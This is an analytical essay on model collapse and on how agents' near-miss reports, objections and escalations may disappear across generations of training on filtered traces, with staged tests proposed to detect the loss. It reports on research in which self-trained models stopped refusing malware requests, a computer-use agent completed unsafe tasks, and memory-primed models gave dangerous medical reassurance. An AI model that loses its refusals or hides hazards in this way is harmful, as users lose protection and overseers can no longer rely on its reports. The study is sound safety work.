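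$$E_n^{\text{replace}} = n\,E_1, \qquad E_n^{\text{accumulate}} = E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < 1.65\,E_1$$

The tenth model's squared error is ten times the first model's if each new batch of data replaces the old data, and 1.55 times if each batch is added to it. In the second case, the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds $1/i^2$ times the first model's squared error. The total never exceeds $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64) times the first model's squared error, however many models are trained.

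The same sum applies to warnings lost by chance. Suppose the first training set has 20 near-miss reports among 100,000 traces, each generation adds 100,000 more, and selection neither favors nor removes warnings. The pool always contains the original 20 reports, so reporting cannot die out. The standard deviation of the number of reports per 100,000 traces never exceeds about 3.6. If each generation's traces replace the previous ones instead, it reaches about 14 after ten generations and continues to grow.

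There is a comparable result for variety. Joshua Kazdan and colleagues studied what happens when successive models fit a bell curve to their predecessors' samples, and Qiao and colleagues restate their theorem. Under replacement, the width of the curve eventually shrinks to zero. Under accumulation, the expected variance settles at a fixed fraction of the original, which depends only on the number of samples per generation, $n$:

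$$\alpha_n = \frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

When the old records are kept, 100 samples per generation are enough to preserve 98.4% of the variance over any number of generations. For a bell curve this also preserves the tail, because the mean and variance determine how common every extreme value is. A collection of agent traces has no such formula that would let a model work out that a database on one server has a misleading name.

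### How realistic the alarming cases are

Schaeffer and colleagues use these results to argue that average error will not rise catastrophically. They note that replacement would require deleting the internet after training a model, which nobody does, and that training sets have been growing, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. They also argue that total collapse is very slow. In the simplest model, the expected number of generations before it happens is proportional to the amount of data times its entropy, a measure of variety. With a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset.

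Ott summarizes a less optimistic result about average error, called strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This doesn't contradict the bound of 1.65, since an error can stay bounded and still stop falling.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some real tail data, but say it is unclear how much or how quickly. In 2025 they knew of no work linking the choice between replacement and accumulation to any kind of collapse other than rising average error. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces, accumulation kept the error far lower than replacement did, and the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender. But the later models trained with accumulation no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses and accessories.

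Their argument about realism also concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, on text from the whole web. Agent traces often enter later, in collections that a developer assembles for one model. Someone choosing 50,000 traces has a reason to leave out last year's, because a weaker model wrote them. *EE-MCP* keeps its old traces while adding new ones, but replacement is plausible for this kind of data, and it can happen without anyone deleting the old traces.

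### A single outside record per generation

Precautions include keeping old data and adding new real data. Van Duijn and colleagues describe anchoring the training data in real human data as the standard mitigation. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends a steady core of human data in every round, a limit on the share of synthetic data, and full records of where the data came from.

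Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) found in *Lost in Retraining* that one outside data point per generation can be enough to prevent model collapse. Gulf News' *As AI learns from AI, experts warn of model collapse* reports that the result was published in Physical Review Letters. They studied exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the Poisson distribution. In each round, the current model generates $M$ samples, the real source adds $m$ new ones, and the next model is fitted to the combined set, sometimes with a prior.

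With no outside data and no prior, the model drifts by chance until it reaches a state it can't leave, as in the Wright–Fisher process. Otherwise the parameters $\theta$ can settle into a stable distribution,

$$p_{\text{st}}(\theta) \propto p_0(\theta)^{2u}\, e^{-2m D(q\,\|\,\theta)}$$

where $p_0$ is the prior, $u$ is 1 if the fitting uses it and 0 if not, and $D(q\,\|\,\theta)$ measures how far the model is from the real source $q$. The number of synthetic samples, $M$, doesn't appear. One real point keeps its influence even when the model's own samples outnumber it a million to one.

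The formula describes a stable state only if the probabilities can add up to 1, which depends on the model and the prior. In a model of interacting magnets, a suitable prior was enough without any outside data. In the Poisson case, a prior that favored low values was not enough, and the rate fell to zero and stayed there until Jangjoo and colleagues included an outside point. They acknowledge that large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes.

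The Poisson case resembles near-miss reports closely enough to show how much the guarantee helps. Suppose the real source contains a report in one trace in 5,000, and each generation consists of 100,000 model-written traces and one real trace ($m = 1$). The long-run rate then follows a gamma distribution with shape parameter $2m/5{,}000 = 0.0004$. Because this is so far below 1, nearly all the probability lies close to zero, and the model would write no near-miss reports in more than 99% of generations. The average would still be one in 5,000, because very occasionally a real report would arrive and multiply by chance until reports were hundreds of times more common than in the source. Total collapse would therefore never be permanent, but an engineer would hardly ever hear about a near miss.

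The pull towards the real source is also slow. Each generation closes about $m/M$ of the gap, so one real trace among 100,000 takes on the order of 100,000 generations to have its effect. Over ten generations, there is a 0.2% chance that any of the ten real traces contains a report. With 5,000 real traces in each generation, about 5% of the total, one real report arrives per generation on average. About 37% of generations would receive none, but in the long run, fewer than 1% of generations would have no reports in the model's own output, because the model would still be copying earlier ones. So the amount of outside data needed depends on how rare the warning is, and a general result about collapse doesn't show this.

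### The share of warnings in a growing pool

The guarantees for accumulation assume that developers add a model's outputs to the pool without filtering them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave human filtering to future work. Because developers filter traces, a more realistic calculation has to include the retention factor $s$, the rate at which warnings pass selection relative to ordinary traces.

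What follows is a toy model. Every generation adds a batch of the same size, the developer never discards anything, warnings are rare, and a model writes warnings exactly as often as they appear in the pool it trained on. When generation $t$ begins, the pool contains $t$ batches, and warnings make up a share $q_{t-1}$ of it. After selection, warnings make up a share $s\,q_{t-1}$ of the new batch. Averaging over all $t+1$ batches gives

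$$q_t = \frac{t\,q_{t-1} + s\,q_{t-1}}{t+1} = q_{t-1}\,\frac{t+s}{t+1}$$

With $s = 0.5$, replacing the old records halves the share every generation. When the old records stay in the training set, the first generation reduces the share to 75% of its original value, and the tenth multiplies it by 10.5/11, a loss of less than 5%. Over many generations the share falls roughly as $t^{-(1-s)}$, here an inverse square root, so the number of generations must roughly quadruple for the share to halve again.

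| Retention factor | Share left after 5 generations, accumulation | After 10, accumulation | After 10, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86% | 81% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 66% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 34% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 17% | 9% | 0% |

The bottom row shows escalations under a strict success filter. No new escalations enter the pool, but the old ones remain in it as it grows.

If the first batch has 20 near-miss reports in 100,000 traces and $s = 0.5$, the pool has about 74 reports among 1.1 million traces after ten generations. The number of reports has nearly quadrupled, but their share of the pool has fallen by two thirds. If what a model learns depends on the number of examples, as the poisoning experiments suggest, a developer who trains on the whole pool may lose very little.

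But training on the whole pool takes eleven times as much compute as training on one batch. A developer with a fixed compute budget will train on a sample of the pool, which researchers call accumulate-subsample. Schaeffer and colleagues report that average error seems to stabilize here too, though they knew of no proof. A random sample of 100,000 traces would include about seven reports on average, and a sample of 5,000 would have a 71% chance of including none. The engineer's original trace would have a one-in-eleven chance of being in the larger sample.

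When a training sample omits a rare warning, the omission does less harm if the old records are kept than if they are replaced, because a later sample may include the warning. But the model trained without it has lost the warning, and the stored record doesn't help that model's users.

The slow decline also depends on the size of the new batches. If each generation adds as many traces as the entire pool holds, it multiplies the share by $(1+s)/2$. With $s = 0.5$, only 6% of the original share is left after ten generations. Schaeffer and colleagues note that some of the guarantees for average error also require AI-generated data to grow no faster than linearly, but cheap agents can write traces far faster than that.

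### Biased selection under accumulation

Qiao and colleagues proved a related result without assuming that warnings are a separate, countable type. Their model also starts as a bell curve, in any number of dimensions. In each generation, the model produces candidates, a selector keeps the fraction closest to some preferred target, and the next model is fitted to everything kept so far, including the original data. The average output converges to the target and the variance shrinks to zero. So selection removes the protection that Kazdan and colleagues found for accumulation.

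The variance shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-\psi}$, where $t$ is the number of generations and $\psi$ is a lower bound on the fraction of the spread around the current average that a round of selection removes in any direction. The exponent $\psi$ therefore plays the same role as $1-s$ in the toy model, and in both calculations old batches dilute the effect of selecting new ones but never cancel it. The distance between the model's distribution and the original one eventually stops growing, so a developer who watched only that distance could think the process was stable after all the variety had gone.

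The proof requires that the selector's preferences peak at a single target and that the model starts near enough to be drawn towards it. A reviewer who likes clean, confident final reports comes fairly close to having a single target. If the reviewer accepts several quite different kinds of report, there are several targets, which Qiao and colleagues expect to slow the collapse.

Qiao and colleagues also trained image generators on three public picture collections. In each round, they generated four times as many pictures as they needed, added a selected quarter to the pool and trained on a random sample from it. When they selected pictures only by similarity to airplanes, the proportions of the ten classes quickly became unequal. In further tests, they divided the real pictures very unevenly among ten parties, each of which could judge candidates only against its own share. After ten rounds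 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, a standard method that keeps pictures near the center of the reference data scored 0.35 on a measure of diversity, compared with 0.48 for random selection. The pattern was less clear elsewhere. On photographs of faces, the same method scored higher than random selection, 0.46 to 0.28. The researchers attribute this to faces being so alike that even a partial reference captures their basic features.

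These image experiments used the original training pictures only as references for selection and left them out of the pool. The experiments therefore test accumulated synthetic data without the protection that the original records would give. Only the theorem and the accompanying bell-curve simulations cover a pool that keeps the original records.

The proposed remedy is to widen the reference. In one version, every party scores each candidate, and the selection favors sets that serve all parties, giving less credit to each additional near-repeat. In the other, the parties build an average reference dataset together. Both use artificial intermediate data, so no party has to share its real records. On CIFAR-10, the two versions scored 0.58 and 0.57 on diversity. For traces, this would suggest including good warnings among the examples of good work that reviewers or scoring models use. If one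 reviewer in ten cared about near-miss reports, the first version would give that preference some weight in the selection, whereas a vote would override it.

### Whether agent traces bring in new information

Some of an agent's trace is new to the model. The engineer wrote the request, and the server produced the list that included the live database. The model generated the decision to take the database off the list and the two sentences in the final report.

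This division matches the regression that Gerstgrasser and colleagues analyzed, where the inputs are always real and the previous model supplies the answers. When each generation's data replaced the last, the error still grew in proportion to the number of generations. Using real circumstances as inputs doesn't protect judgements that pass from model to model. In a medical experiment discussed in the next section, models likewise kept declining even though the X-ray images were real.

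New near misses are still valuable. If the warning about the engineer's database vanishes from the training data, another company's badly named database may produce a similar near miss next month, and an agent with a good habit of reporting will describe it. But the supply of new near misses depends partly on the model, because a server returns only what an agent requests. An agent that skips the listing step never sees the evidence that the live database was in danger.

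Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, offer a way to decide what counts as outside information. They draw a network with an arrow from each source to each model that learns from it. Natural data and models that never update are stable sources. In their analysis, a model avoids collapse if every model whose outputs reach it, directly or through others, can be traced back to a stable source. If one model trains only on its own outputs and a second learns from it, both collapse, even if the second also learns from a stable source.

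Collapse here means an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would give, so the result doesn't cover rare cases in the tail. Applied to judgements alone, it still shows what to look for, which is a stable source. A model that learns when to object only from its own earlier objections has no stable source for that decision. A frozen archive of old traces would be one, and so would a base model pretrained on human text, if the developer returns to it every generation.

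People also provide new information. If an engineer replies to a warning by saying she has renamed the database, her reply is a human judgement that the warning was worth giving, and it enters the trace beside the model's own words. If she writes that the agent should stop padding its reports, that is also new information, and it counts against warnings. Later events can also show whether a warning was right. Suppose an agent objects to a plan but goes along with it, and the plan fails a week later for the reason the agent gave. The failure shows that the objection was right, but it appears in a different trace, and a model can learn the connection only if someone joins the two records.

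Many training sets include automated runs, which have no engineer to reply and usually end when the tests pass. The tool results in these runs are real, but only the model judges whether a warning was worth giving.

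## What experiments show about warnings in retrained models, and how to test for their loss

A developer can calculate how fast chance, selection and text generation settings should remove warnings, but a short search of the literature found no published experiment that counts near-miss reports, objections or escalations from one generation of retraining to the next. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* describes rare cases becoming rarer as image generators and language models retrain on their own outputs. That makes a similar loss in agent traces plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

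The closest experiments test the loss of warnings and dissent only indirectly. Some researchers have retrained models on their own clinical reports, where leaving out a collapsed lung resembles an agent leaving out a near miss. Others have checked whether models still refuse harmful requests after training on their own outputs, and a refusal resembles an objection.

### Clinical text over four generations

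He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, studied what happens when AI-written text fills hospital records and later models train on it. They trained a first model, generation 0, on real records and had it write a synthetic set of the same size. For each of the next four generations, they trained a fresh copy of the original pretrained model only on the previous generation's text, with no selection of records, and had it write the next set. Because every generation started from the same pretrained model, any decline had to come through the data.

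They repeated this with several models, and the paper's main figures come from more than one of them. They trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model from 2019, on 216,307 chest X-ray reports. Its vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200, and by the last generation 95% of its reports followed one narrow template. They trained Qwen3-8B, a much newer model with 8 billion parameters, on notes about glaucoma patients. Terms for the subtypes of glaucoma, which doctors need to choose a treatment, became 78.5% rarer. The larger, newer model therefore lost specialized content too, although it had only 800 real notes to learn from.

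In the experiment closest to the engineer's case, a bigger version of GPT-2 received patients' diagnoses and medications and wrote instructions for them to follow after leaving the hospital. He et al. counted clinically actionable phrases, including advice on medication, follow-up appointments and warning signs that call for emergency care. These fell from 7.89 to 1.18 per 1,000 words, and from the third generation on, stock pleasantries outnumbered them. If the rate fell by the same proportion each time, each generation kept about 62% of the previous rate. A filter with a retention factor of 0.62 would have the same effect, though this experiment used no filter.

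The figure is limited evidence about warnings because it combines warning signs with other advice. The count also relied on matching set phrases, so it would miss advice in unusual words. The paper describes the later instructions as excessively long in one place and as shorter in another. If they grew longer, the rate per 1,000 words would fall even if each patient received as much advice as before. The advice was also not rare to begin with. The real instructions averaged 139 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so the starting rate was about 0.8 actionable phrases per patient.

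The text generation settings probably caused part of the decline. The discharge model used a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.9. Top-p limits each draw to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to the chosen total, so no other token can be drawn. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* warns that very small top-p values remove rare options. Even 0.9 can remove them. Suppose agents report 1% of near misses, and a single word determines whether they report or stay silent. A low temperature would only make the reports rarer, but a top-p of 0.9 removes them in one generation, because the routine word already has a probability of 99%.

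### Real X-rays and missing findings

The next experiment kept the situations constant and passed only the responses from model to model. Each generation of R2GenGPT, a system that connects an image encoder to Meta's language model Llama-2, was trained on the same 9,781 real X-rays, paired with reports written by the previous generation. The share of unique reports fell from 96.2% to 0.9%. By the last generation, the system wrote the same reassuring text for patients with pneumonia, heart failure or lung masses. False reassurance, meaning a report of no acute findings when the patient had a critical one, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

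Even the 40.3% may understate the failure. He and colleagues describe it as four in ten reports, and by then 95.2% of all reports called the X-ray normal. If the 40.3% is a share of all reports, including those on healthy patients, the system may have reassured nearly everyone who had a critical finding. That would fit the average detection rate for five critical findings, which fell from 80% to 8%.

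Some of the other numbers conflict. In one analysis, detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) fell from 82% to 30%. In another, the share of X-rays on which the system supposedly identified one rose from 34.2% to 95.2%. He and colleagues interpret the rise as invented findings, but also report that the rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%. A simpler explanation is that the second analysis counted "no pneumothorax" as a detection. Normal chest reports usually rule out pneumothorax, and 95.2% is exactly the share of reports that called the X-ray normal.

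The detection analysis checked for negations only in the 30 characters before each keyword. In a phrase such as "no focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax", the "no" is 45 characters before "pneumothorax", so the check would miss it and count a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) as detected. It would correctly treat the pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) as absent. This is an inference from the published numbers, but it would explain why detection of pleural effusion fell to nearly zero while detection of pneumothorax seemed to hold up.

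He and colleagues also combined detection, invented findings and usefulness into a safety score. They give its decline as 55% (from 0.843 to 0.381) in one place and 70% in another. Only the 55% figure fits the components. With 8% detection and 20% invented findings, the formula cannot produce a score below 0.29, and a 70% decline would require 0.25.

### Whether rare findings went first

He and colleagues conclude that rare but critical findings vanish from the models' output. After four generations, a sample of GPT-2's X-ray reports in their study did not mention any masses, nodules or fractures, but still mentioned pneumonia, effusion and enlarged hearts. In their separate experiment with a model that generates X-ray images, the most common conditions kept roughly their original share, while the shares of pneumonia and other less common conditions declined.

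R2GenGPT doesn't fit the pattern. Its detection of enlarged hearts fell below 10%, although this was the most common condition in the image experiment's X-rays, at 65%. The model still produced normal reports. It wrote its reports by beam search, which favors probable text, and reports of disease vary more in their wording than normal reports do. A common finding can therefore disappear because no single way of describing it is as probable as the standard normal report.

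To show that rare content goes first, a study also needs to compare rare and common content generation by generation. He and colleagues mostly emphasize the change from start to finish, but their counts for 790 mixed clinical notes allow a rough check. After one generation, the number of distinct medical terms had fallen by 29% and the number of distinct words overall by only 4%. This is weak evidence that specialized content goes first, because the synthetic notes contained about 40% fewer words than the real ones, and shorter texts usually contain fewer distinct terms. The four synthetic sets were similar in length. Between the first and last, distinct medical terms fell by 52% and distinct words by 68%, so the specialized terms disappeared more slowly than the rest.

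The study is therefore good evidence for a somewhat different claim. When models retrain only on their own outputs, with settings that favor probable text, the most common response displaces the others, even when the situations that call for the others remain frequent. For an agent, the most common response is a final report that the task is done.

### Real data, more data and filtering

He et al. tested remedies on GPT-2 with 5,000 X-ray reports per generation. In some runs, they replaced part of the synthetic text with a fresh sample of real reports each generation. In another, they used only synthetic text but increased it from 10,000 to 25,000 reports over the four generations. The table compares each final model's perplexity on real reports (lower is better) with that of generation 0, which was about 5.4.

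| Training set in each generation | Perplexity on real reports | Compared with generation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 211.5 | 39 times |
| 25% real | 8.2 | 1.5 times |
| 50% real | 6.8 | 1.3 times |
| 75% real | 6.2 | 1.1 times |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.1 | 1.5 times |
| Synthetic only, growing amount | 346.6 | 64 times |

Including 25% real data prevented nearly all of the rise in average error, as the theory of mixing in outside data would suggest, but it did not preserve variety. The final model used 43 distinct words with 25% real data and 62 with none, compared with thousands at generation 0 (the paper gives both 6,025 and 3,611). A developer who checked only perplexity would have missed this loss.

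Making a quarter of the training data real also does little to protect rare findings. Each generation has 1,250 real reports, so a finding that appears in one real report in 5,000 would reach the training set in only about 22% of generations.

Adding synthetic text didn't help much. He and colleagues argue that it made the decline worse, but perplexity was 211.5 with the fixed amount and 346.6 with the larger sets, and the first figure has a standard deviation of 209, so the difference could be noise. The larger sets preserved slightly more variety, with 84 distinct words compared with 62, and 30 distinct medical terms compared with 18, out of 68 at the start. Each generation trained only on the newest model's text, so the experiment doesn't test accumulation. The amount of text also grew only in proportion to the number of generations, which, by Xu and colleagues' analysis, is too slow to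 keep chance errors bounded.

The filter kept the three-quarters of synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and gave preference to the least typical half of the real reports. With 25% real data, filtering raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93 and the density of medical terms from 48.8% to 64.7% of its original level. The abstract describes filtering combined with real data as effective in preserving diversity, which overstates the result for a model with a vocabulary of 93 words. Both parts of the filter ran together, so the experiment can't show which one helped. The preference for unusual real reports seems the more likely cause, since keeping typical-looking synthetic reports should narrow the output if it has any effect on variety.

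He and colleagues recommend that at least 50–75% of the training data be real. Their evidence for that range is how well models predicted real text and the quality of the images they generated. The text experiments that tested remedies did not measure false reassurance or count warning signs, so a developer can't use them to determine how much real data would keep warnings in a model's reports.

### Refusals after self-training

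In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after training on AI-generated tasks. In Absolute Zero, one model invents coding problems and solves them, and a program checks the answers. AgentGen trains a 70-billion-parameter model on traces of planning tasks in artificial environments. SEAgent operates a computer and practices on tasks that get harder as it improves. Unlike the chain of successors in the medical study, each model continues from its own weights, so the experiments test whether it keeps earlier habits that its new training doesn't exercise.

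Shao and colleagues tested whether four Absolute Zero models still refused harmful requests after self-training, using three standard collections of such requests. The share of safe responses fell in all twelve comparisons, by 2.7 to 11.6 percentage points. Some of the individual drops could be due to chance, but all twelve are very unlikely to be. The researchers also gave 160 requests to write malware to the two models that specialize in code, and refusals fell much more steeply. The smaller model refused 50 before self-training and 1 afterwards, and the larger refused 52 before and 8 afterwards. AgentGen's model also became less safe in a test of agent behavior.

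Shao and colleagues inspected the self-generated data and found ordinary coding tasks with nothing harmful in them. In a follow-up experiment that closely resembles a developer filtering for successful traces, they collected every problem the smaller coding model had solved correctly and trained a fresh copy on those solutions by imitation, without rewards. Its safe-response rate fell to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after the original reward-based training and 70.5% before any self-training. A model can therefore lose a protective response by learning from its own verified successes, even when no example contradicts that response. The poisoning experiments don't rule this out, because their planted examples were still in the training set, whereas the coding data contained no refusals.

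Shao and colleagues tried to repair the damage self-training had done to one model with a short round of safety training. On one set of harmful requests, the model's safe-response rate was 64.0% before self-training, 59.5% after it, and 62.75% after the safety training.

The evidence from SEAgent is weaker. On a test of computer use, its rate of completing unsafe tasks rose from 39.5% to 55.3%, and its rate on phishing websites rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. But the test had only 140 cases across ten types of risk, so a single case could shift one type's rate by about seven points, and the rate fell for one type. SEAgent had also become much better at ordinary tasks, and an agent that completes more tasks will complete more unsafe ones. Its success rate on ordinary word processor tasks, for example, rose from 4.4% to 31.8%.

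In the appendix's detailed phishing example, the agent had no warning to lose, although the paper's main text says it lost its awareness of phishing sites. Before self-training, the agent clicked on a text box, waited and gave up, so it avoided the dangerous button by failing at the task. Afterwards it was competent enough to click the button. A second example shows a clearer loss. When the user asked for a frightening picture to insert in a video and scare viewers, the agent refused before self-training and did the work afterwards.

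### Agents that change without retraining

Shao and colleagues also report a much larger fall in refusals, from 99.4% to 54.4%, for a coding agent that had accumulated notes from past tasks and read them while it worked. The agent's weights never changed, so the result concerns memory, not retraining. Another memory experiment used records that the researchers wrote by hand, in which users gave low ratings to advice to see a doctor and high ratings to reassurance. After reading such records, Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user with a gunshot wound in the chest to rest and breathe deeply. In a similar case, Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call emergency services. Low ratings for escalation can therefore discourage it in some models, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a successor were trained on those records.

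In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) also studied agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory and tools but not their weights, so their results on lost safety are not evidence about retraining. Their test design is still useful. They ran each changed agent beside an unchanged copy on the same tasks, with further changes switched off during the test. A developer can compare a successor with its predecessor in the same way.

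The way that benchmark selected its tasks is poorly suited to measuring a decline. Das and colleagues searched for cases where the unchanged agent behaved safely and the changed one did not, which was reasonable because they wanted to find failures and trace their causes. But agents vary from run to run. If a developer keeps only the tasks on which the predecessor happened to warn, the predecessor will appear to warn every time, and even an identical successor will seem to have declined. The developer should choose the tasks before running either model.

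### How many runs a test needs

A developer could look for warnings in ordinary work, but at a rate of 20 in 100,000 this takes many runs. If the successor warned as often as its predecessor, 15,000 runs would contain three warnings on average and none about 5% of the time ($e^{-3}$). The developer therefore needs 15,000 runs without a warning to have evidence of a decline at the usual 5% level. A successor that warned half as often would produce none in only 22% of such tests, so the test would usually miss the decline. An 80% chance of detecting a halving takes about 100,000 runs if the developer knows the old rate exactly, and about 180,000 runs of each model if not.

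Staging the situation is far cheaper, and it separates a change in reporting from a change in how often hazards arise. The tester sets up a server with a badly named live database, asks each model to free disk space, and reads what it reports. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of runs in which the old and new models warn, the number of runs needed for each model is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

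The constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 60% to 30%, the test needs about 40 runs per model.

| Old model warns in | New model warns in | Staged runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 40 |
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 60% | 50% | 385 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |

The last row matches the scenario in which agents reported 20 of 2,000 near misses, and it shows that some tests need many runs even with staging. Staged runs can still show whether such a rare habit has disappeared altogether. If a model still warned 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no warnings in 300 staged runs would be only about 5%.

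A developer who compares each model only with the one before can also miss small losses. If reporting fell by a sixth in every generation, from 60% to 50%, then 42% and 35%, detecting each drop would take hundreds of runs. Detecting the total drop from the first model to the fourth would take about 60 runs of each. The developer should therefore keep the first model and test every successor against it.

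### What to stage and what to count

The 40 runs should cover many different hazards. If all of them used the database task, a successor could report that hazard reliably just because that one warning survived in its training data. Real traces are a good source of hazards, since a tester can rebuild a server as it was when an earlier agent nearly deleted the wrong thing. Some hazards should be absent from the training data, so that the test measures the general habit of reporting hazards as well as memory of particular warnings.

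Objections and escalations need separate test scenarios. To test objections, the tester can have other agents agree on a flawed plan, then check whether the model disagrees in writing and whether its final report still includes the disagreement after the others overrule it. Testing escalations requires a decision that only a human can make and a way to hand it over, like the tool in *Knowing When to Stop*. The test should also include runs without any hazard, because otherwise a successor that warned about everything would score perfectly.

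A yes-or-no score is too coarse for a near miss. The tester can record whether the agent ran a check that revealed the hazard, avoided the accident, reported what had nearly happened, and named the cause in its report. An agent that no longer lists files before deleting them has a different problem from one that lists them and corrects its mistake but doesn't report it. Both models should run with the same harness, standing instructions and sampling settings, because a change in temperature or top-p could produce a difference unrelated to retraining.

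Staged tests show that a habit has weakened but not where the loss occurred. To find out where, the developer also needs to count warnings among all the traces the old model wrote and among those that passed selection. If the share of warnings drops between the two, the filter is responsible, and the size of the drop gives the retention factor. If the share holds steady and the successor still reports fewer staged near misses, it either learned too little from the warnings or learned from the other traces not to report them. The literature seems to lack an experiment that repeats these counts over several generations.

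### Checks that can miss the decline

In the medical study, several ordinary quality checks stayed level or improved while the reports got worse.

| Check | Result | Change over the same generations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's perplexity on its own text | 1.08, close to perfect | Perplexity on real reports rose to 211.5 |
| Distinct words in Qwen3-8B's glaucoma notes | Rose from 11,195 to 37,456 | Terms for glaucoma subtypes fell by 78.5% |
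| Medical terms in discharge instructions | Rose by 239.8% | Mentions of the patient's own medications fell by 69.1% |
| R2GenGPT's invented findings | Steady at about 20% | Detection of critical findings fell from 80% to 8% |
| R2GenGPT's average report length | Steady at about 68 words | Unique reports fell from 96.2% to 0.9% |

Each of these has a counterpart for agents. A successor can predict its predecessor's traces well because both leave out the same things. Its final reports can be long, varied and free of false claims and still omit every near miss. Searching traces by keyword can mislead in the same way as the pneumothorax count, since a report of "no problems" contains the word "problems".

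Task scores can be just as misleading. The smaller coding model in the Absolute Zero experiments went from 50 malware refusals to 1, while its score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 54.0% to 72.6%. A developer who chose between the two versions on the mathematics score alone would have picked the one that had almost stopped refusing.

Human reviewers noticed the decline in the medical study. Two physicians, who didn't know which generation had written which text, edited 100 discharge summaries until they were acceptable. They changed 56.8% of the text from a model trained on real summaries, 65.4% after one round of retraining, and an average of 87.6% after two and three rounds. He et al. still argue that voluntary review will fail in practice because busy readers miss errors in fluent text. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test hurried review, since the physicians were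 asked to correct every summary.

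## Weighting rare records in training, and what it costs

If tests show that a successor reports fewer near misses than its predecessor, the developer can upweight the remaining reports, which means making them count for more in the next round of training. This involves either repeating a record or multiplying its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. With $\ell_i$ as the loss on record $i$ and $w_i$ as its weight, training minimizes

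$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A near-miss report with a weight of 5 has about the same influence as five copies of it at the ordinary weight of 1. A weight can also apply to part of a trace. Only two sentences in the engineer's trace warn about the misleading name. Increasing the weight of those two strengthens the warning without strengthening thousands of words of routine commands. The successor still processes the tool results that led up to the warning.

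### Finding the warnings first

Weighting helps only the warnings that someone has identified. Suppose 20 of 100,000 traces contain near-miss reports, and a classifier (a model trained to sort records) finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other traces. It would flag 16 real reports and about 1,000 traces without one, so weighting every flagged trace would mostly strengthen traces that contain no warning. People can check the flagged traces first, which takes about 85 hours per generation at five minutes per trace.

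The search is easier if every final report has a field for near misses that the developer can read, much as aviation collects near-miss reports in a separate system. But agents fill it in only when they notice a near miss and choose to mention it. A program that searches the tool results could find some of the others. In the engineer's case, it could compare the script's first list with the databases it finally deleted, and flag any trace where an item was removed from the list before the deletion.

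Objections rarely leave evidence of that kind, and unusual ones are the hardest to find because a classifier detects objections that resemble its training examples. Suppose familiar and unusual objections are equally common, the classifier finds 80% of the familiar ones and 20% of the unusual ones, and each objection it finds gets a weight of 5. On average, familiar objections count 4.2 times as much as before and unusual ones 1.8 times, so unusual objections fall from half of all objections to 30% in one generation. If the developer also keeps the total share of objections constant, unusual ones become rarer than they would be without weighting.

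The partial references that Qiao and colleagues studied have the same weakness. A developer can partly compensate for it by reading traces from plans that later failed or discussions in which one agent gave way to the others.

### Undoing the filter

If warnings made up a share $p$ of the traces before selection, giving each surviving warning a weight of $1/s$, where $s$ is the retention factor, restores that share:

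$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\,sp}{1-p+\frac{1}{s}\,sp} = p$$

Survey statisticians make the same correction when some groups answer less often than others. With $s = 0.5$, about 10 of 20 near-miss reports survive, and each surviving report counts twice.

The correction restores the average but does not recover the lost records. Ten reports that count double are more likely to disappear by chance than 20 that count once. In the family-line calculation with $s = 0.5$, the weights raise the chance that 20 reports last ten generations from 1% to about 82%, compared with 97% without selection.

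The developer also has to know $s$, which is hard to estimate from a few records. If a filter keeps every ordinary trace and, on average, half of the warnings, it will usually keep between 6 and 14 warnings out of 20, giving estimated weights from 3.3 to 1.4. Errors compound when the developer reuses an estimate. If $s$ is actually 0.4 and the weight stays at 2, warnings shrink by a fifth in every generation, and 20 become about two after ten generations. A weight based on the filter alone also does not correct for losses from sampling at low temperature.

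Weighting fails when $s = 0$, because there are no records left to weight. This happens to escalations under a strict success filter, so the developer has to exempt identified escalations from the filter.

### Reserving a share of the training set

Another approach is to decide what share $q$ of the training weight warnings should have. If a training set has $N$ traces, $k$ of which contain warnings, each warning needs a weight of

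$$w = \frac{q\,(N-k)}{k\,(1-q)}$$

With 20 reports in 100,000 traces and $q = 0.1\%$, the weight is about 5. It rises to 20 for five reports and 100 for one. The developer doesn't need to know $s$, because the weight rises automatically when selection removes more warnings. But with fewer warnings, the method relies more on repeating each one.

Choosing $q$ requires an estimate of how often near misses happen. If near misses occur in a share $m$ of traces and the current model reports a fraction $r$ of them, the silent ones make up $m(1-r)$ of the data. A successor that learns the weighted mix exactly reports a fraction

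$$r' = \frac{q}{q+m(1-r)}$$

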